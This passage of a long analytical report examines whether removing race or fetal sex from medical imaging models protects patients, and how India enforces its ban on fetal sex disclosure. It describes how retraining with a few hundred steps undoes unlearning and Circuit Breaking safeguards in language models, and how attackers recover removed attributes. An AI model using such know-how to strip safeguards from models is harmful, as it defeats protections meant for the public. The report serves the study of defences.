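Between 41% and 84% of the original advantage over guessing remained. A developer who watched only the adversary would have thought the attributes were nearly gone, because its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. On new tweets, which the encoder had not been trained to disguise, the first figure in the last column rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

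Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. Making it larger helped with some attributes but not others. Using five adversaries at once cut the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten, the network no longer learned its main task.

The race labels in this experiment were estimated from where people lived and which words they used, so the classifiers were partly detecting dialect. The comparison between the adversary and its successor is still valid because both used the same labels.

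A year later, Song and Shmatikov found that an attacker could partly reverse the removal. Their attacker trains a separate model without safeguards and uses its embeddings to help interpret the protected ones. They tried this on photographs of faces and of places, and on the health records of 55,000 people, from which they had deleted age.

| Attribute | Guessing | No removal | After adversarial training | After the attacker's reversal |
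|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, from faces | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| Type of place, from photographs | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Age band, from health records | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 32.6% |

For race, adversarial training removed nearly half of the attacker's advantage over guessing, and the reversal restored most of what the training had removed. In the health records, the reversal had little to restore, because adversarial training had barely hidden age. The training also lowered accuracy on the model's real task, predicting an index of mortality risk, from 84.3% to 80.2%. Putting more weight on the adversary did not help, and on faces it made race easier to infer, perhaps because the adversary dominated the rest of the training.

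Song and Shmatikov also tested a method that held up better, which penalises the encoder directly for the information its embedding carries about the attribute. On the health records, the attacker identified the age band 26.6% of the time, and the reversal raised that only to 27.1%. On faces, the reversal raised accuracy on race from 53.3% to 54.3%. The method lowered accuracy at the main task on faces by about two percentage points, but with stronger settings some of the models failed to learn that task at all. The choice of method evidently matters, although none of these methods came close to removing the attribute.

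### Embeddings of medical scans

On chest X-rays, Askari and Golnari found that LEACE hid race better than sex. On chest CT scans, Zheng and colleagues checked their adversarial training only with linear models. Neither group tried to reverse the removal as Song and Shmatikov did, so a determined attacker might recover the attribute more accurately than their results suggest.

*Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* describes attacks on ordinary embeddings, from which no attribute had been removed. The attacks probably inferred sex more accurately than they would in practice, because the attacker's labeled scans came from the same collection as the target's.

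The same study points to a way round attribute removal that needs no probe. For each scan in two collections, one of 150 people and one of 69, the researchers found the other scan in the same collection with the most similar embedding. With the most revealing encoder, this closest match belonged to the same person more than 90% of the time in the larger collection and up to 99% in the smaller one, even though the scans were weeks or years apart and nobody had trained the encoders to recognise people.

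An attacker who matches a hospital's embedding to another scan of the same patient can look up the patient's sex or race in that scan's record. Erasing sex from the embedding might not prevent this, since many other features distinguish one brain from another. The researchers did not test matching after erasure. Each person's scans came from the same study, which could have made them easier to match. The smaller collection also had up to 12 scans per person, so a search often had several correct answers.

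This route matters more for race than for fetal sex, because a fetus rarely has an earlier record that states its sex. According to the study, guidelines issued by the European Data Protection Board in 2026 include both linking records and inferring new facts about a person among the risks that anonymous data must exclude. A hospital that had erased race from its embeddings therefore still couldn't promise anonymity if the embeddings could be linked to a patient's other records.

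### Restoring what unlearning removed

Someone with a copy of the weights can train the model further, which usually defeats unlearning in language models. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred training steps, sometimes fewer, consistently undo existing methods for making models resist tampering. (Each step adjusts the model's weights using a small batch of examples.) To explain this, they quote Jain and colleagues, who found that later training tends to add a thin "wrapper" over an ability and leave the ability in place. A little more training on a related task then brings it back.

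O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model does better if it never learns the unwanted material. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing documents that might contain knowledge related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. Both filters first searched for key terms, and the milder one then used a small classifier to review the flagged documents from the final phase. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power of the whole training run and did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

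They compared filtering with Circuit Breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes the forbidden subject. The two worked about equally well when attackers could only ask questions, but filtering was much stronger when attackers could retrain the models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the removed subject matter, more than ten times as much as the models protected after training withstood.

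O'Brien and colleagues found that even training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly restored the forbidden knowledge in models protected by Circuit Breaking, but not in the filtered models. If unlearning in medical imaging is equally fragile, a hospital that adapts a model to its own scanners could accidentally restore the model's ability to reveal the attribute.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain. The collection they used contained 24,453 documents, and its creators spent more than $200,000 on it and the related tests.

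### From language models to imaging

Filtering is likely to work less well in imaging. O'Brien and colleagues argue that it can remove precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but in their experiments it did not reliably prevent more general tendencies, such as writing insults. A patient's sex is in every chest X-ray, so there is no small part to remove. Leaving out whole groups also fails, since models trained on a single race still reveal race.

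In another experiment, which is an even closer parallel, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the right passage of text. The filtered models answered well when given that passage. Circuit Breaking prevented this, but every defence failed against an attack that combined the passage with further training.

Removing a fact from a language model is a safeguard when the user doesn't have that fact either, but the scan given to an imaging model always contains the attribute. A user who wants to learn a patient's sex from an X-ray only needs the model to turn the image into useful numbers, which it has to do to diagnose anything.

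Retraining also takes less compute in imaging, because DenseNet-121 has about 8 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as the language models in these tests. Large collections of chest X-rays with recorded race already exist, so a shortage of data would not slow an attacker here as it might in biology. Labeled fetal scans are much scarcer, which gives developers of ultrasound software a better chance of stopping an attacker.

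Filtering out images of the fetal genitals is the case most like *Deep Ignorance*, because their appearance on a scan is fairly specific knowledge that only some of the training images show. But recognizing them is an easy task, so the filter would probably delay an attacker for less time than its counterpart in biology.

The experiments on unlearning in medical images did not test whether further training could restore a forgotten attribute. One useful test would be to train the unlearned model and a model that had never learned from such scans to recognise sex, then compare how many labeled scans each needs. If the unlearned model needed far fewer, unlearning had left much of the ability behind. If both needed the same number, unlearning had worked as well as could reasonably be hoped, although a user could still recover the attribute by training the model.

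An attacker with the weights still needs a patient's scan, or an embedding of it, to learn anything about that patient, and someone with the scan can use another model. Removing an attribute from the weights is therefore most useful when the model is much better than anything else the attacker could get. That may be true of a specialised fetal ultrasound model, but it is not true of chest X-ray models.

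### Someone who has the scan

The developer can edit their encoder's output to remove an attribute, and controls what the edited output contains. But a person who has the scan can run any other encoder on it, and no edit the developer chooses changes that encoder's output.

A user can recover the attribute with a public encoder, even one that was never trained on medical images. The network that revealed race in Glocker and colleagues' tests was trained on everyday photographs, and it also identified sex from chest X-rays with an AUROC above 0.90. In the brain MRI study, an encoder trained on natural images identified sex with a balanced accuracy of 79% to 87%.

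A network trained directly on labeled X-rays does better still, and the radiologists whom Yang and colleagues tested could often judge sex without one.

A company that removes information about patients' sex from its chest X-ray model may make the model fairer, but it hardly changes what hospital staff, or anyone else with the images, can find out. That would be true even if every developer in the country did the same, as long as one older model could still be downloaded.

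The attribute is protected at this level only if the user gets a changed image or no image. Hiding the attribute by changing the image is difficult. Solomon and colleagues' editor left sex readable at its neutral setting, and that setting was not neutral for every patient. In one example, the network put the chance that the X-ray was a man's at 29% for the original and 99% for the edited version. Such an error misleads a casual user, but someone who knows how the editor behaves could learn to allow for it.

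Withholding the image is more reliable. A hospital can keep its scans on its own servers, run the model there and send out only the answers. This does not work for people who must look at the scans to do their jobs. An Indian radiologist who performs an ultrasound will see the fetus, and changing the model cannot affect what the radiologist knows.

### What removal can still achieve

Supporters of removal can reply that few people are determined attackers. Many of those who might misuse an attribute are curious or careless employees who would look at it if it were displayed on a screen but never train a classifier to recover it. Removal stops them, and it forces everyone else to find labeled scans and learn how to use them. So supporters can argue that a method is worth having even if it only reduces an attacker's success.

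The reply is convincing when the people with the skill to mount an attack are also the ones who would misuse the result. It is weaker when they can sell or share their work. A linear probe for RAD-DINO's embeddings has only 768 weights and a constant, so it is small enough to email. Once one person has trained it, anyone with access to the same embeddings can use it. LEACE would make that probe nearly useless, but a small neural network might still recover the attribute and is not much harder to share.

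The usefulness of the remaining information also depends on the attacker's purpose. Partial removal protects better against someone who needs the truth about one person than against someone who profits from averages. If a method is right about a yes-or-no attribute 56% of the time, parents would learn very little from it about their own fetus, although they might act on it anyway. An insurer that used it to sort 100,000 applicants would misclassify many of them but could still shift its costs from one group to another.

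Removal works best when users receive only the model's answers. An answer is computed from the embedding, so it cannot reveal more about the attribute than the embedding does, and it usually reveals much less. If a developer removes as much of the attribute as it can from the embedding, withholds the weights and scans from users, and checks the scores for differences between groups, even a skilled user has little information from which to recover the attribute. But most of that protection comes from controlling access. The smile detector's embeddings revealed gender 83% of the time, while people who saw only its scores could do little better than guess.

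### Methods and access levels

In this table, "tested" means researchers have measured how much of an attribute, or of another forbidden ability, a user could recover. "Inferred" means the result follows from how the method works or from related experiments. For methods that leave the scan unchanged, the entries in the last column are based on evidence from chest X-rays and brain MRI. It is unknown whether a public encoder could be used to predict fetal sex from views that don't show the genitals.

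| Method | Answers only | Embeddings | Weights | Scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks and refusals | Tested on still ultrasound images and chatbots: some failures | Inferred: no protection | Inferred: no protection | Tested: no protection |
| Equal answers for each group | Tested on records and faces: close to guessing | Tested on faces: gender still readable | Inferred: no protection | Tested: no protection |
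| Adversarial training | Inferred: reveals no more than the embedding | Tested on text, faces and health records: partial protection. Unknown for scans beyond linear probes | Tested on faces: other layers still usable | Tested: no protection |
| LEACE | Inferred: reveals no more than the embedding | Tested on chest X-rays: partial for race and age, weak for sex | Inferred: no protection, because the user can skip the edit | Tested: no protection |
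| Unlearning | Unknown for attributes | Unknown for attributes | Tested on language models: a few hundred steps undo it. Unknown for imaging | Tested: no protection |
| Filtering the training data | Unknown for attributes | Tested on faces and chest X-rays: race still readable | Tested on language models: resists 10,000 steps. Unknown for imaging | Tested: no protection |
| Editing the scan, with the original withheld | Inferred: partial protection | Inferred: partial protection | Inferred: partial protection | Tested on chest X-rays: partial protection |

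## Can a ban catch those who break it?

Breaking a ban on revealing fetal sex takes no technical skill, because the radiologist usually knows the sex and only has to say it. A ban therefore works only if doctors choose to obey it or expect to be caught, and India convicts very few people for breaking its ban.

### An offence that nobody reports

Police hear about most crimes from victims. In an illegal sex test, the family and the doctor both want the deal, and both can go to prison for it, so neither has a reason to report the other.

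The message can also be hard to detect. Mishra and Jain describe a woman in Uttar Pradesh whose husband and in-laws took her for what they called a routine check-up. The doctor told her to pray for a report written in blue ink, not red. After the scan, the doctor congratulated her and said the pen was blue. She understood from her family's relief that blue meant a boy. The family had paid 25,000 rupees. Another doctor wrote "100 per cent" on the hand of an activist posing as a client, which also meant a boy.

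An inspector who checked the first clinic's files would find an ordinary report in blue ink. On Form F, the record that clinics keep of each scan, the patient signs that she does not want to know the sex of the fetus, and the doctor signs that he has "neither detected nor disclosed" it. A patient and doctor who have agreed to break the law can easily sign both statements. The wording is harder on honest doctors, because a radiologist who glimpses the genitals while measuring the thigh bone has detected the sex even if he tells nobody.

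The woman can have the abortion later at another clinic and give a different reason for it. Neither clinic's records would then connect the abortion to the scan.

The person most likely to complain is a pregnant woman whose family forced her to have the test, and the Act does not punish her. The Pioneer's *UP man booked for trying to kill pregnant wife* (2026) reports one such complaint, from a 22-year-old woman who said her husband had arranged an illegal test, pressed her to abort a girl and tried to strangle her when she refused. Police opened a case against him and three relatives under the general criminal code and the dowry law. The alleged test became known only because of the alleged violence, and the newspaper names no doctor or clinic.

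### Cases and convictions

Mishra and Jain report that India had 3,158 court cases and 617 convictions under the PCPNDT Act in 25 years. The figures come from *Empowerment of Women Through Education* (2021), a report by the Lok Sabha Committee on Empowerment of Women. The Home Ministry quoted them the next month in a letter to state governments and police chiefs, *Fifth Report of Parliamentary Committee on Empowerment of Women* (2022).

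Two earlier counts show how the total grew. Counterview (2016) quotes a report covering 1994 to 2014, and the government gave newer figures to the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2016).

| Counted up to | Cases | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2,021 (court and police) | 206 |
| March 2016 | 2,152 | 306 |
| 2021 | 3,158 | 617 |

Convictions rose from about 15 a year in the first two decades after the Act took effect to more than 50 a year after that. The 617 convictions are about 20% of all cases, but many cases were still pending, so the conviction rate among finished cases must be higher. Enforcement also varies greatly by state. Mishra and Jain report hundreds of pending cases in Rajasthan and Maharashtra, and none in 18 states.

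A newer figure covers only the offence of disclosing a foetus's sex. Indian states recorded 184 such cases from 2023 to 2025, according to data the health ministry gave the Rajya Sabha on 11 August 2026 (Kshatriya, 2026, *Gujarat accounts for 15.2 pc of India’s foetal sex communication cases*). In Gujarat, the count rose from 4 to 19, then fell to 5. Officials probably looked harder in the peak year, or a few raids produced most of its cases, since doctors there are unlikely to have broken the law nearly five times as often for a single year.

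A rough calculation shows how small these numbers are. Over 25 years, 617 convictions is about 25 a year. The estimate that Rastogi and Sharma cite for 1995 to 2005 is as many as 480,000 sex-selective abortions a year:

480,000 / 25 ≈ 19,000 abortions for each conviction

The two figures cover different periods, and researchers disagree about the number of abortions. The report that Counterview quotes attributes 1.3 million missing girls a year mainly to sex selection, which gives one conviction for every 123,755 cases. There could also be far fewer cases per conviction today. With 50 convictions a year and half as many abortions as estimated for 1995 to 2005, there would be one conviction for every 4,800 abortions.

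The chance that any one test leads to a conviction is lower still. About half of all tests show a boy, and those are just as illegal, so 19,000 abortions imply at least 38,000 tests. In addition, some of the convictions were for faulty paperwork. But the risk adds up over many tests. If every test carried the same risk, a doctor who did 200 a year for ten years would have about a 5% chance of conviction.

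### Fines and prices

Varsha Deshpande, a lawyer who has exposed many illegal operations, told Mishra and Jain that a test costs as little as 5,000 rupees in villages and up to 200,000 in cities. The maximum fine for a doctor's first offence is 10,000 rupees, less than half what the doctor with the blue pen charged for one test. With one conviction for every 38,000 tests, the expected fine is about a quarter of a rupee per test.

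The threat to a doctor's career is far greater. The Act's section on penalties, reproduced in Supreme Court Observer's *Deficiencies under PCPNDT Act, 1994* (2026), requires officials to report an accused doctor to the state medical council, which can suspend the doctor's registration as soon as a court frames charges. A first conviction removes the doctor from the register for five years, and a second does so permanently.

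These penalties deter only people who have a registration to lose, and some of the operators Mishra and Jain describe have no medical qualification. Even a qualified doctor may not stop. An activist told Mishra and Jain about one in Maharashtra who resumed his illegal practice after his release on bail, until officials arrested him again.

### Vans, second-hand scanners and blood tests

Registration ties a scanner to a clinic, so illegal operators use scanners that officials don't know about. In 2023 an agent in Rajasthan offered a fetal sex test for 10,000 rupees to a pregnant woman who already had a daughter. She was taken far into the desert, where a radiologist scanned her in the back of a van. He told her it was a girl and asked whether she wanted an abortion then and there. The woman was working with campaigners, and the police arrived as planned. The radiologist ran a registered centre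 in Jaipur and used a second-hand machine for his illegal work.

Rajan Chaudhary, whose organisation took part in that operation, says that refurbished scanners are 60 to 70% cheaper than new ones and that sellers check very little. The cheapest machines cost about 200,000 rupees, so 20 tests at 10,000 rupees each would cover the price, not counting the agents' share.

In Karnataka's Mandya district, operators set up portable scanners in small sugar factories near the cane fields, and agents brought in clients from far away. Police broke up one group in 2023, but another appeared within months, and officials uncovered more in 2025. Police could not find out where the scanner had come from.

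Families also travel to states where enforcement is weaker. The activist Sabu George told Mishra and Jain that Maharashtra is among the stricter states on sales of ultrasound machines, while Uttar Pradesh, Bihar and Rajasthan are less strict. So even if a strict state closed its illegal clinics, many of its residents could still select for sons elsewhere.

A blood test can reveal a fetus's sex without a scan. Fragments of the fetus's DNA circulate in the mother's blood, and if a laboratory finds pieces of a Y chromosome there, the fetus is probably a boy. The test works from about the tenth week, when ultrasound is still unreliable for determining sex.

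Indian law covers blood tests for fetal sex, because its definition of prenatal procedures includes taking a woman's blood for analysis. But a blood sample is easy to mail to a laboratory in a country where telling parents the sex is legal, and the laboratory can email the result back. Indian officials can inspect laboratories only in India. Official case counts do not separate blood tests from scans, so it is hard to tell how many families use the blood tests.

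Some operators cheat their clients by skipping the test. Mishra and Jain describe agents who show families a pre-recorded video of a fetus on a laptop, sometimes without any examination. Chaudhary said that even the scanner in the van did not fully work. A guess is right about half the time, and a family that discovers the fraud cannot complain without admitting to a crime. If the operator says "girl" and the woman has an abortion, the family may never find out. About half of the fetuses aborted after such guesses would be boys, so the fraud would have little effect on the sex ratio, but families would still end pregnancies because of a made-up answer.

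### Decoy patients

Decoy patients are the most direct way to prove the offence, because the decoy hears the doctor's answer herself. But officials need a pregnant woman who is willing to take part. Agents also look for likely clients, such as women whose first child is a girl. An operator who serves only families recommended by people he knows would be very hard to catch this way.

Little money is available for decoys. A district can receive 5 million rupees a year under India's campaign to save and educate girls, launched in 2015. According to the Lok Sabha Committee on Empowerment of Women, 500,000 of this has to cover training, publicity material, decoys and rewards for informers. Deccan Herald's *States yet to fully enact 1994 Act banning foetus sex determination* reported that the health ministry had told the committee that only 12 states were running decoy programmes.

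The case can still collapse after an arrest. Women who had acted as decoys told Mishra and Jain that people linked to the accused were still calling them years later, offering bribes if they withdrew their complaints or helped with bail. Savita (2017), in *PCPNDT Act Implementation Poor in Several States, says Govt Report*, lists the main reasons a government report gave for lost cases: a lack of witnesses, insufficient evidence and settlements out of court. A decoy solves the first two problems only if she is still willing to testify at trial.

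### The Supreme Court's rulings of 2026

In June 2026 the Supreme Court called for strict enforcement of the Act. Officials had searched a doctor's ultrasound centre in Maharashtra in 2016 and found blanks in its copies of Form F. The doctor argued that the blanks were accidental. Supreme Court Observer reports that the court held they were not trivial, in line with the Gujarat High Court's 2008 ruling on incomplete forms. The court quoted its own 2019 ruling that such records are often the only way to make sure a clinic is not testing for fetal sex.

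The doctor lost, but the case also shows how slow prosecution is. A magistrate accepted it on 9 June 2016. Ten years later, on 11 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled only that the magistrate had been right to do so. By then, the doctor had got his scanner and his registration back.

In August, in *State of Uttar Pradesh and Another v. Brij Pal Singh and Another* (2026), the Supreme Court of India decided who may investigate violations. The case arose from a 2017 decoy operation that led to a raid on a hospital. The police registered the case and filed charges, but the Allahabad High Court quashed them. High courts had disagreed about whether the police could do this, and the judgment lists nine earlier decisions on each side.

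The Supreme Court held that investigation belongs to the "appropriate authority", the officials whom each state appoints under the Act. For a whole state, this is a panel made up of a senior health official, a representative of a women's organisation and a law officer. The police may assist only when the authority asks. The court gave several reasons:

- The Act says that a court may take up a case only on a complaint from the authority, or from someone who has given the authority 15 days' notice. A police investigation could therefore never lead to a trial under the Act.
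- The government's rules tell the authority not to involve the police "as far as possible".
- The work needs medical and technical knowledge that the police lack.
- Doctors need protection from harassment.

The national government had argued for a larger police role, warning that excluding the police would give offenders "backdoor immunity". The health ministry pointed out that the Act gives the authority no power of arrest. In a concurring opinion, Justice Kotiswar Singh answered part of this concern by listing help the authority may request, such as tracing suspects and digital or forensic work. The police can still investigate separate crimes under other laws.

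The ruling works better for cases of faulty records in a registered clinic than for cases involving a van in the desert. Health officials can interpret a Form F better than police officers can, but they have less experience following agents across state borders. The rules also require them to complete an investigation within 48 hours.

The judgment may complicate a plan in Maharashtra to charge repeat offenders under the state's law on organised crime. Justice Singh wrote that the police may not use another offence to open an inquiry into sex determination. An organised crime charge based only on illegal tests might therefore fail.

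The ruling already puts older cases at risk. In *Naresh Kumar Gupta & Anr vs State Nct Of Delhi And Anr*, a Delhi High Court judgment from November, Datta (2026) applied it to an equipment dealer accused of selling without registration. Police opened the case in 2017, and a magistrate took it up in 2022 based on their charge sheet. The appropriate authority did not file its own complaint until November 2024. According to LiveLaw's *Subsequent Complaint By Appropriate Authority Can't Cure Illegal Cognizance* (2026), this could not save the prosecution, because a later complaint does not make it lawful for the magistrate to have taken up the case.

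Courts are more divided about flawed searches. The Supreme Court of India mentions an earlier case that it quashed because the head of the authority, acting alone, had ordered the search. But *Illegal Search Doesn't Automatically Warrant Quashing Of Criminal Complaint* (Chishti, 2026) reports that in September the Punjab and Haryana High Court let a case against an ultrasound centre continue. A defendant can spend years arguing about how the investigation began before any court considers what the doctor told the family.

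### How a ban could work with so few convictions

The strongest evidence that the ban worked is Nandi and Deolalikar's estimate that it added 14 to 26 girls per 1,000 boys by 2001. Courts had convicted only 206 people by 2014, so they must have convicted very few by 2001. If the estimate is right, most of the benefit must have come from something other than punishment.

The most likely explanation is that the ban changed the behaviour of ordinary doctors more than that of determined offenders. A doctor with a good practice may refuse to tell parents the sex of the fetus because it is illegal, or because 25,000 rupees is not worth even a small risk of losing their medical registration. Families then have to find an agent and pay more, and some give up.

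Rastogi and Sharma found that the ban had more effect in poorer households, which fits this explanation. However, the same pattern would appear if sex selection had been spreading faster among poorer families in the comparison states.

If the explanation is right, the benefit should also shrink over time, as agents direct families to doctors who are still willing. The long decline in Maharashtra's ratio after the state's own ban is consistent with that, but the spread of ultrasound and the shift to smaller families could also explain it.

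A few well-publicised penalties may also matter more than many that get little attention. South Korea's sex ratio peaked in the year it suspended eight licences, but demand for sons was also falling, so it is hard to say how much the suspensions contributed to the later decline.

Officials could test the ban directly by sending decoys to a random sample of registered clinics, not only to those under suspicion, and counting how many refuse. If nearly all refused, the ban would be working on ordinary doctors, and officials could concentrate on unregistered operators. If many agreed, the low number of convictions would be much more worrying.

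### Watching pregnancies instead of doctors

China's monitoring of second pregnancies had one advantage over policing doctors, because a pregnancy that ends without a birth is much easier to notice than a doctor telling parents the sex of the fetus. But Das Gupta found that parents avoided the monitoring by selecting the sex of their first child. India would need a very large staff to monitor second pregnancies, and doing so would be highly intrusive.

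A milder version could use records that India already collects. Form F lists how many sons and daughters the patient has. Officials could link the forms to birth records and look for clinics whose patients with only daughters later have unusually few girls.

Suppose a clinic scans 400 such women. Without selection, about 194 would have a girl. If 40 of those 194 have abortions, the clinic's patients have 360 babies, of whom 154 are girls, compared with the 175 or so expected in 360 births. Chance alone would produce a gap that large at one or two clinics in every hundred, so it could justify an inspection but not a prosecution. The method would also lead inspectors to the wrong clinic if women had their lawful scans there and their illegal tests in a van.

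### A private model and a stored image

Suppose a husband copies an image from a lawful scan and runs a model on it at home to learn the sex of the fetus. If such a model worked, this offence would be even harder to detect than a doctor's hint. The radiologist would have disclosed nothing, the Form F would be complete and true, and a recorder on the scanner would show a normal examination. Investigators could not send a decoy either, because there would be no seller to approach.

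The husband may not be breaking the law by running the model. The Act forbids using prenatal diagnostic techniques to determine sex, and it defines those techniques through medical procedures such as ultrasound or taking samples. A court would have to decide whether analysing an existing picture counts. If he told his wife the sex, the ban on communicating it would apply more clearly.

A hospital can more easily catch an employee who runs a model on stored scans if it logs who opens each image. Someone who opened thousands of fetal scans would stand out in the logs, although someone who copied one image for a relative probably would not.

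An online service that sold answers would be much easier to test than a clinic, because officials could send it images without involving a pregnant woman. They could upload 100 old scans of fetuses whose sex at birth is on record and check the answers. A service that guessed would be right about 50 times, while a working model would do clearly better. Under the August ruling, health officials could ask the police for digital and forensic help with such a case. If the company were abroad, though, officials might be able to prove the offence but not stop it.

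An agent who keeps a model on a laptop and has families send images by phone falls between these two cases. He needs no scanner or van, and he can serve clients in any state. But he still has to find customers and take payments, so decoys would work against him. Messages also last longer than a remark about a pen. If officials seized his phone, they could identify far more clients from it than from a seized scanner.

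## What each approach costs patients

Removing an attribute can make a model worse at diagnosis, a ban on disclosure can harm the children born because of it, and limits on scanners can leave patients without a scan. How serious these harms are depends on how closely the attribute is tied to disease and on how families and clinics respond to the rules.

### Attributes tied to disease

Suppose a disease affects 300 of 1,000 patients in one group and 100 of 1,000 in another. A perfect test flags these 400 people, 300 of whom belong to the first group. A positive result therefore raises the chance that a patient belongs to the first group from 50% to 75%, even though the test doesn't use group membership.

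To hide the group completely, the test would have to flag the same number of people in each. If it flags 200 in each, it misses at least 100 sick people in the first group and raises at least 100 false alarms in the second. That is 200 errors among 2,000 patients, or 10%. No other number does better. For two groups of equal size with disease rates p₁ and p₂, a test that reveals nothing about the group has

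error rate ≥ ½ |p₁ − p₂|

The bound is zero when the disease is equally common in both groups, so a developer could in principle hide fetal sex without lowering diagnostic accuracy when the task is to find a defect that affects boys and girls equally. Real methods are less precise, and Askari and Golnari's method for erasing sex, age and race slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy and left much of the information about sex in place.

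### What the least-privilege theorem rules out

Some researchers hoped to build embeddings that contain only what a task needs. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* that this is usually impossible. They accept that the correct answer itself reveals something, as in the 75% example, and call this the fundamental leakage. They then ask how much more an attacker can learn from the embedding.

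Let Y be the correct answer, Z the embedding and S some attribute, and let Ŝ be the attacker's best guess at S. An embedding meets their condition at level γ if, for every attribute S,

Pr[S = Ŝ(Z, Y)] / Pr[S = Ŝ(Y)] ≤ 2^γ

The top line is the attacker's success rate with both the embedding and the answer, and the bottom line is the rate with the answer alone. If γ is 0, the embedding doesn't improve the attacker's success rate.

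They measure usefulness similarly, by dividing a classifier's accuracy on the task by the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. By the theorem, if this ratio is greater than 2^γ, the embedding cannot meet the condition at level γ. For example, if half the patients have a disease and the classifier is right 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The embedding must then multiply the attacker's success rate by essentially 1.6 or more for some attribute.

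The result holds for every training method, but it assumes that no image determines the answer with certainty. That is realistic for many chest X-ray findings, which radiologists can disagree about. The assumption fails when a fixed rule computes the answer from the image. A developer can then meet the condition perfectly by sending only the answer.

The theorem shows that hiding every attribute at once is impossible, but hiding one chosen attribute, such as fetal sex, may still be possible. The attribute that leaks could be an artificial grouping of images that nobody cares about. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that developers can sometimes limit what an embedding reveals about a single attribute.

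Their experiments suggest that the leaks can still matter. They trained networks on photographs of faces to predict one of 12 attributes, such as whether the person was smiling. For every task, the embedding revealed at least one other attribute to a troubling degree. When they used gradient reversal to hide the attribute that leaked most, that attribute leaked less but another leaked more. Erasing race from a hospital's embeddings could likewise expose sex or age, so the hospital should test for those again afterward.

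### Fairness at a new hospital

Supporters of removal also expect it to make diagnoses fairer. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports a test of this idea on 3,456 models trained to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR. Some had ordinary training, while others used methods meant to reduce differences between groups, including adversarial training.

Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between patient groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that decide whether an X-ray is normal, 0.71 for race in models that detect fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in models that detect a collapsed lung.

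This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that removing linear traces of race from embeddings barely changed the gap between racial groups. Both findings could be right. Some training settings might make a model encode more about patients and also perform less equally across groups, without one causing the other. Kim and colleagues also left the encoder unchanged, while adversarial training changes the whole network. They measured AUROC, while the larger study compared error rates.

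At the hospital that supplied the training images, ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Adversarial training and another method closed this gap while keeping a similar overall AUROC.

Among models that classify X-rays as normal or abnormal, the fairer ones, with smaller gaps in error rates between groups, had larger gaps in calibration. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients who score 0.3 have the disease. A doctor who uses poorly calibrated scores to decide who needs a CT scan could overestimate the risk in one group and underestimate it in another.

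Fairness also did not transfer reliably to other hospitals. The correlation between fairness at the first hospital and fairness elsewhere was negative in five of 16 combinations of finding and attribute, and weak in three more. One model trained on Stanford X-rays wrongly cleared sick men and sick women about equally often at Stanford, but in Boston it wrongly cleared sick women 3.2 percentage points more often than sick men.

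Removal did help with this problem. The researchers tried several ways of choosing a model using only data from the first hospital, then measured the chosen models' fairness gaps in 42 tests elsewhere. Choosing the model whose embedding revealed least about the attribute gave smaller gaps than choosing the model that had been fairest at the first hospital. Adversarial training also had the best average result of the six training methods. Partial removal can therefore improve fairness even when it would not stop an attacker.

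The researchers warn against removing an attribute that is a cause of disease, as sex is for breast cancer. A model that ignored sex would underestimate the risk for women and overestimate it for men.

### The threshold that all patients share

Some differences in error rates between groups may have a simpler remedy than removing a capability from the model. Suppose a model gives each X-ray a score, and a hospital counts scores above some threshold as positive. In group A, two healthy patients score 0.2 and 0.4, and two sick ones score 0.6 and 0.8. In group B, everyone scores 0.2 higher. Within each group, every sick patient scores higher than every healthy one, so the AUROC is 1.0 for both. But at a threshold of 0.5, group A has no errors, while one of the two healthy patients in group B gets a false alarm. Raising the threshold for group B to 0.7 would fix this without changing the model.

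Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models, which combined nine public encoders with 13 findings. They tested patients from the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert hospitals separately:

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant racial difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
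| Models with a significant racial difference in false alarms | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false alarms, per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |

The difference is between the racial groups with the most and the fewest false alarms. The pattern also appeared with encoders trained on racially balanced data and with an encoder with random weights, so more balanced training data would probably not remove it.

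The zeros in the first row do not rule out racial differences that matter to patients. In a typical model for MIMIC-CXR, a racial difference in AUROC had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, so the test could have missed smaller ones. Lotfinia and colleagues also did not test whether removing race from the embeddings or changing the thresholds would reduce the false alarms.

Separate thresholds for each race require staff or software to enter the patient's race for every diagnosis. That would make race an explicit input to the tool, so a hospital in the United States would have to treat the tool as a possible source of discrimination. Lotfinia and colleagues cite an alternative from Lotter, who reduced a racial difference in missed disease by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views. A hospital can do that without using anyone's race.

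### Audits and diagnoses that need the attribute

All these comparisons relied on records of patients' race, sex or age. Of the six chest X-ray collections in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert recorded race. Nobody can use the collections from Spain and Vietnam to check whether a model misses more disease in one racial group than in another.

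A hospital can still audit a model for racial bias after removing race from it, as long as the hospital keeps race in its records. If it deleted race from those records too, it would lose its best way of noticing that bias.

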